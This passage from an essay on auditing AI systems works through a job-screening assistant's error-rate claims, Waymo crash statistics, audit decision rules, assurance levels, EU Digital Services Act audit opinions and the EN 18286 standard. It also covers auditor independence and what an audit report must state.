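The proposal still requires someone to define the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates, and COMPAS's developer replied that the program was fair by another measure. More monitoring would not have settled the dispute. Conformal Fairness, one method the paper recommends, assumes that the audit data are exchangeable with the data used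 to set the system up, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This assumption fails if applicants change over time, which is when the auditor needs the result.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial of a complete audit of this kind. Evidence from practice is limited in general. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and related controls and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use or over long periods.

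### Self-driving cars

The use of self-driving cars supplied evidence that testing could not. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety in advance, and that uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

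Ten years later, at the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
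| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The first row depends on an estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records. Without adjusting for those unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a separate study in which independent researchers counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

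This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in those places. It doesn't yet support a claim about deaths, even though the distance is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Human drivers at the 2016 rate would have had only about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too low for a comparison. The data cover only surface streets, not motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

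The record also pools many versions of the software, so it describes the service's history better than its latest release. Waymo evaluates each release separately before using it, and can then check its safety against crash data from the road. After 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, Waymo could reject the hypothesis that a new release causes such crashes as often as human drivers do. For serious injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles without one. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence within days or weeks. Evidence about deaths would take much longer, and Waymo would probably replace the software first.

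### Outcomes that nobody observes

Waymo could build this record because crashes are visible and US rules require the company to report them. The employer can't build a similar record of wrong rejections, because it sees how the people it hired perform but never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. Even if nine in ten of its hires turn out well, that rate doesn't show how many of the people the assistant turned away would also have done well.

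The 1% claim is easier to check than suitability because it concerns the employer's stated conditions, which recruiters can check against an application. But if one applicant in 20 is qualified, recruiters have to read about 4,000 new applications to find the 200 qualified people for each monthly test. At €10 per application, that costs €40,000 a month.

Reading only the rejected applications takes less work, but a simple random sample of them reveals little. Suppose the assistant rejects 8,500 of 10,000 applicants, including 15 of the 500 qualified ones, which is three times the limit. A random sample of 500 rejections would contain fewer than one of the 15 on average. It is more efficient to read all 300 applications that narrowly missed the passing score and one in 20 of the other 8,200. If the recruiters find nine qualified people in the first group and one in the second, the one counts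 as 20, so the estimate is 29 wrong rejections, or 5.8% of qualified applicants. Without that one person the estimate would be nine, or 1.8%, so the auditor would need several months of such samples before relying on the figure. The recruiters should not see the assistant's recommendations, since they might just agree with them.

Some signals are easier to collect and can show where to look for problems. The provider can track the share of applicants rejected, the number of pages its converter fails to read and how often recruiters overrule the assistant. It can also repeat the consistency checks, such as comparing PDF and Word versions of the same CV, on a sample of live applications. These signals don't measure the error rate, and a rise in rejections may only mean that the applicants are less qualified.

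To learn about suitability itself, the employer has to give some rejected applicants a chance. It could interview a small random sample of those who recruiters think meet the conditions, without telling the interviewers what the assistant recommended, and hire the ones who do well. After a year or two, it could compare their work with that of employees the assistant had passed.

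## Deciding what the audit report may conclude

Suppose the auditor tests the claim that the screening assistant wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants. The auditor runs it once on each of 1,000 randomly chosen qualified applicants, and it rejects 10. That is exactly 1%, so the assistant seems to pass, but a slightly worse assistant could have got the same result by luck.

### Compliant, in breach, or neither

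The auditor needs a rule with three possible conclusions. At 95% confidence, they are:

- With 4 or fewer wrong rejections, the test shows that the assistant complies.
- With 16 or more, it shows a breach.
- With 5 to 15, it shows neither.

The auditor finds these numbers by imagining an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1%. Such an assistant would wrongly reject 4 or fewer applicants in about 3% of tests, and 16 or more in about 5%. Allowing a fifth rejection would raise the first figure to about 7%, which is too high for 95% confidence.

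The middle range is wide, and good systems often end up in it. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets the 4 or fewer rejections needed to pass only about 44% of the time, and nearly all its other tests are inconclusive. With 2,000 applicants, the assistant could have up to 12 rejections and still pass, which it would do about 79% of the time. A provider with a good assistant therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

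Even when the result is inconclusive, the auditor should publish the range of true rates compatible with it. For ten rejections in 1,000, that range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. "Neither" means only that this test was too small to settle the question, not that the assistant is probably close to the limit.

### Who bears the doubt

Manufacturers have the same problem when they measure parts. Suppose a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm thick, and the gauge can be wrong by 0.02 mm. Inspectors use a guard band, a margin between the permitted limit and the cutoff for accepting a part. If they accept only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less, they scrap some good shafts but let very few bad ones through. If they reject only shafts that measure more than 10.02 mm, they keep the good ones but let more bad ones through. Without a guard band, a shaft exactly at the limit has about an even chance of being accepted.

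The table applies these three rules to the test on 1,000 applicants.

| Rule | Most wrong rejections allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1.5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider must prove compliance | 4 | 44% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| The auditor takes the count at face value | 10 | 99% | 12% | 1% |
| The authority must prove a breach | 15 | Almost 100% | 57% | 15% |

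Under the first rule, a good product often fails, so the provider bears the risk of an uncertain result. The last rule shifts that risk to qualified applicants, because an assistant that rejects them at one and a half times the permitted rate passes more than half the time.

Under ISO 14253-1, an international standard for measuring manufactured parts, uncertainty counts by default against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier must measure a part safely inside the limit to prove that it conforms, and a customer must measure it safely outside to prove that it doesn't. The same principle suits the AI Act. A provider should need 4 or fewer rejections to advertise its assistant as compliant, and an authority should need 16 or more to fine the provider. With 10 rejections, neither the claim nor the fine would be allowed.

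The rule also affects how much testing the provider wants. If an authority must prove a breach, the provider benefits from a small test. With 100 applicants, it takes four wrong rejections to show a breach, so the test would miss an assistant with a true rate of 2% about 86% of the time. If the provider must prove compliance, 100 applicants are never enough, even if none are wrongly rejected. The auditor should choose the rule before testing and state it in the report, as accredited laboratories do when they declare that a product meets a specification.

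### How much the auditor takes on trust

The 95% in these rules accounts only for chance in which applicants were tested, not for the possibility that the provider supplied incomplete records or a different model. The level of assurance indicates how much confidence an opinion is meant to give readers and how much of that confidence depends on the company's own statements.

Financial auditors commonly distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures, then report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, they test the records themselves and state an opinion that the accounts are fair. An auditor who only read the screening assistant's internal test results could give limited assurance about the 1% claim. To give reasonable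 assurance, the auditor would at least have to repeat some of the tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most advanced models. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | The company's statements are mostly true |
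| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews, records of computing use | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
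| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. At the second, they might confirm that the company followed its own release rules for a particular product. The auditor can rule out deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs, only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying arms control treaties.

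In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, and level 2 achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. They recommended level 1 for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Level 3 requires the auditor to account for the company's use of computing power so that no large training run stays hidden, which is technically difficult. Auditors also need secure ways to examine models, but one promising system had been tried only on small models that were not in production. Level 4 would also require checks on the hardware, including taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

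The faster cryptographic proofs and on-site access that appeared in autumn 2026 are steps in this direction, but neither accounts for everything a company does with its computers.

The levels apply to whole companies because a correct finding about one product can mislead readers about the company's other products. For example, the screening assistant's provider might submit its standard version for the audit and sell a less careful version to one large customer.

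A higher level of assurance doesn't compensate for an inconclusive test result. If the assistant wrongly rejects 10 of 1,000 applicants, the 1% claim remains unproved even if the auditor has unlimited access to the company. Conversely, a test with only 2 wrongful rejections is weak evidence about the product on sale if the auditor had to take the provider's word for which model was running.

### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

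The EU already requires annual audits of some companies that use AI on a large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The audits cover content recommendation systems, among many other things. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examines 19 of the audit reports and explains that people had long called for outside verification because they doubted platforms' own data.

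These audits are meant to give reasonable assurance. According to Tremau, which sells services in this field, the auditor must therefore verify the platform's statements independently. Nobody can check billions of videos, so auditors take samples and have to estimate the risk of missing a problem.

The auditor gives an opinion on each legal obligation and then an overall one. An opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to the law as reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 93*, an opinion is positive if all the evidence shows compliance, and the auditor adds comments for remarks that don't substantially affect the outcome. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer.

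KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second year of audits. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself. Of the opinions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. Yet 19 of the 23 overall opinions were negative, because there are so many obligations that most platforms fail at least one, and one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one late notice from one with serious faults. An audit of the screening assistant should therefore report on each claim separately.

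In the first year, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers, declining to give an opinion on whether the platforms had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the European Commission was already investigating these platforms. An association of audit firms had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

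This is a weak reason for silence. Every auditor lacks some evidence, but can still report what the available evidence shows and add that an investigation is under way. If auditors stay silent whenever the authorities suspect a breach, customers learn less about the suspected platforms than about others.

A shortage of evidence is a better reason for an auditor to issue a disclaimer, which means reaching no conclusion. In the second year, Zalando's auditors reached no conclusion on many obligations because they had too little evidence. In the first year, the auditor of X, the social network, reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the records of its risk assessments, because the auditor couldn't verify that the records existed. In such cases, the auditor should state what was missing and why. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses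 access without good reason. Otherwise, a company that expects a negative opinion could withhold its records to get a disclaimer instead.

Auditors have also treated open investigations inconsistently. KPMG reports that X received no negative opinion on any single obligation in the second year, but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason. A written decision rule would have prevented this.

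### Evidence of process

Auditors of platforms use two kinds of test. In control-based testing, they check whether the company's procedures exist and work. In substantive testing, they check the results directly, for example by sampling complaints and seeing how the platform handled them. At Zalando, the auditors often found procedures in place, but these were never good enough to support an opinion, so they always did some substantive testing too.

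Auditors of AI systems will face the same choice. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, concerns procedures. It specifies a quality management system, meaning the rules, roles and records with which a company controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. "Quality" here means compliance with the AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces part of the draft, notes that the usual definition also includes customers' expectations. Under the standard, a provider therefore can't claim quality on the grounds that employers like its product.

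The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, contains the following main requirements:

- The provider translates the law into requirements for each system that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify.
- It writes test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results.
- The tests must be reproducible, and the provider must keep written evidence of the results.
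- Top management assigns responsibility for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- The provider has procedures for data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents.

The draft also recommends consulting the people affected. It says a company developing a recruitment system needs to consult workers and their representatives to find out which effects to investigate.

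Supporters of this approach think good procedures are the best evidence available when nobody can measure the outcome well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard and pressed for clear requirements that strengthen accountability. Procedures also cover things that a test can't. A reliable procedure for checking updates gives some assurance about every later version of the screening assistant, and a provider that investigates complaints may discover kinds of failure that no auditor thought to test.

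Critics reply that such evidence shows only that the paperwork is in order. Albert found that the platforms' first auditors mostly checked whether a risk assessment was on file and matched the stated remedies. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any specific feature should have had one. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also noted that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance.

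The critics are right that a certificate of conformity with EN 18286 is compatible with almost any error rate. Two providers could follow the standard perfectly even if one set its limit for wrong rejections at 1% and the other at 20%. An assessor could object that 20% isn't an appropriate level of accuracy, but the draft contains no number to support the objection. So if someone later showed that an assistant rejects one qualified applicant in five, this wouldn't prove the certificate false.

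An auditor can still test claims about procedures, and the critics go too far if they conclude otherwise. "The provider tested every update before release" is a claim about events, and one missing test record would refute it. X told its first auditor that it had assessed certain data risks separately, but couldn't produce the assessment. Written limits and reproducible tests also make outcomes easier to check, because the auditor can repeat the provider's test and compare the results.

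The supporters' argument has a different weakness. People trust procedures in aviation partly because decades of accident records show that airlines with good procedures have few crashes. Nobody can collect such a record when the outcome can't be measured, so procedures may be the best evidence available but still weak.

An auditor can partly solve this by testing whether the procedures catch faults. Suppose the auditor prepares 20 altered versions of the screening assistant, each with a different serious fault, and submits them as ordinary updates without telling the staff who test them. If the staff stop all 20, the zero-failure bound suggests that they miss at most about 14% of such faults. If they let six through, the procedures work badly, however good their documentation is. This trial needs management's cooperation and covers only the kinds of fault that the auditor invented.

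For the 1% claim, the auditor should therefore never accept evidence of procedures in place of a count, because the count is feasible. For claims about future versions or failures that nobody can test in advance, the auditor should report evidence of process under its own heading, with a conclusion such as "the provider followed its release procedure for all seven updates this year". Similarly, a provider that follows EN 18286 is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but it still has to show separately that the assistant is accurate.

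### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that hopes to be hired again can draw different conclusions from the same test results. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties, even though the Commission was investigating. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the unsettled law. For the second audit, X hired BDO, which followed the industry's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

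Changing auditors isn't proof of wrongdoing, and some EU rules require companies to rotate auditors because a long relationship can also make an auditor lenient. But other audit firms could see that the most critical auditor lost its client.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards. The fee must not depend on the result, and the lead auditor should own no shares in the company. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff who move between the two should wait before working on an audit. No client should provide too much of a firm's income. Other professions often set the threshold for a single client at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but this may be hard to meet when only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. For level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

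The AI Act leaves the screening assistant's conformity assessment to its provider, so the law doesn't require an outside auditor. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. An employer could insist on an outside audit and pay for it. That would remove the provider's influence over the auditor, but employers also have less to lose from a wrong rejection than the applicant does.

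### What the report must state

The report should make clear exactly what the auditor established. The table shows what an auditor of the screening assistant might write.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, with the configuration record attached; the supplier declared the model's version, and the auditor couldn't confirm it |
| Operating domain | CVs in English, as PDF or Word files, for nursing and office jobs; criteria entered through the standard form |
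| Access and level of assurance | Black-box access to the language model, full access to the provider's own code; limited assurance |
| Tests and decision rule | One run on each of 1,000 qualified applicants; 4 or fewer wrong rejections show compliance, 16 or more show a breach |
| Result and uncertainty | 10 wrong rejections, or 1%, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 1.8%; neither compliance nor breach shown |
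| Claims not tested | Leaks of other applicants' data; influence of an applicant's sex; scanned CVs |
| Expiry conditions | Any change to the model, instructions, converter or scoring rule; otherwise six months |
| Who paid | The provider, which chose the auditor and accounts for 12% of its income |

The report should also explain why the auditor did not test certain claims, because running out of time should affect a reader's trust very differently from the provider refusing access. It should also state that the provider itself chose the 1% limit.

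Expiry conditions work only if someone checks them. Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, which automatically flags or downgrades a certificate when an important assumption no longer holds. The screening assistant's provider could publish a page showing the audited version beside the version in use, and the certificate would lapse as soon as the two differed.

Some of the evidence will be confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In this example, a fair summary would have to include the words "neither compliance nor breach shown". If the provider advertised the assistant as "independently audited, with an error rate of only 1%", both claims would be true, but employers would wrongly conclude that the assistant had passed.
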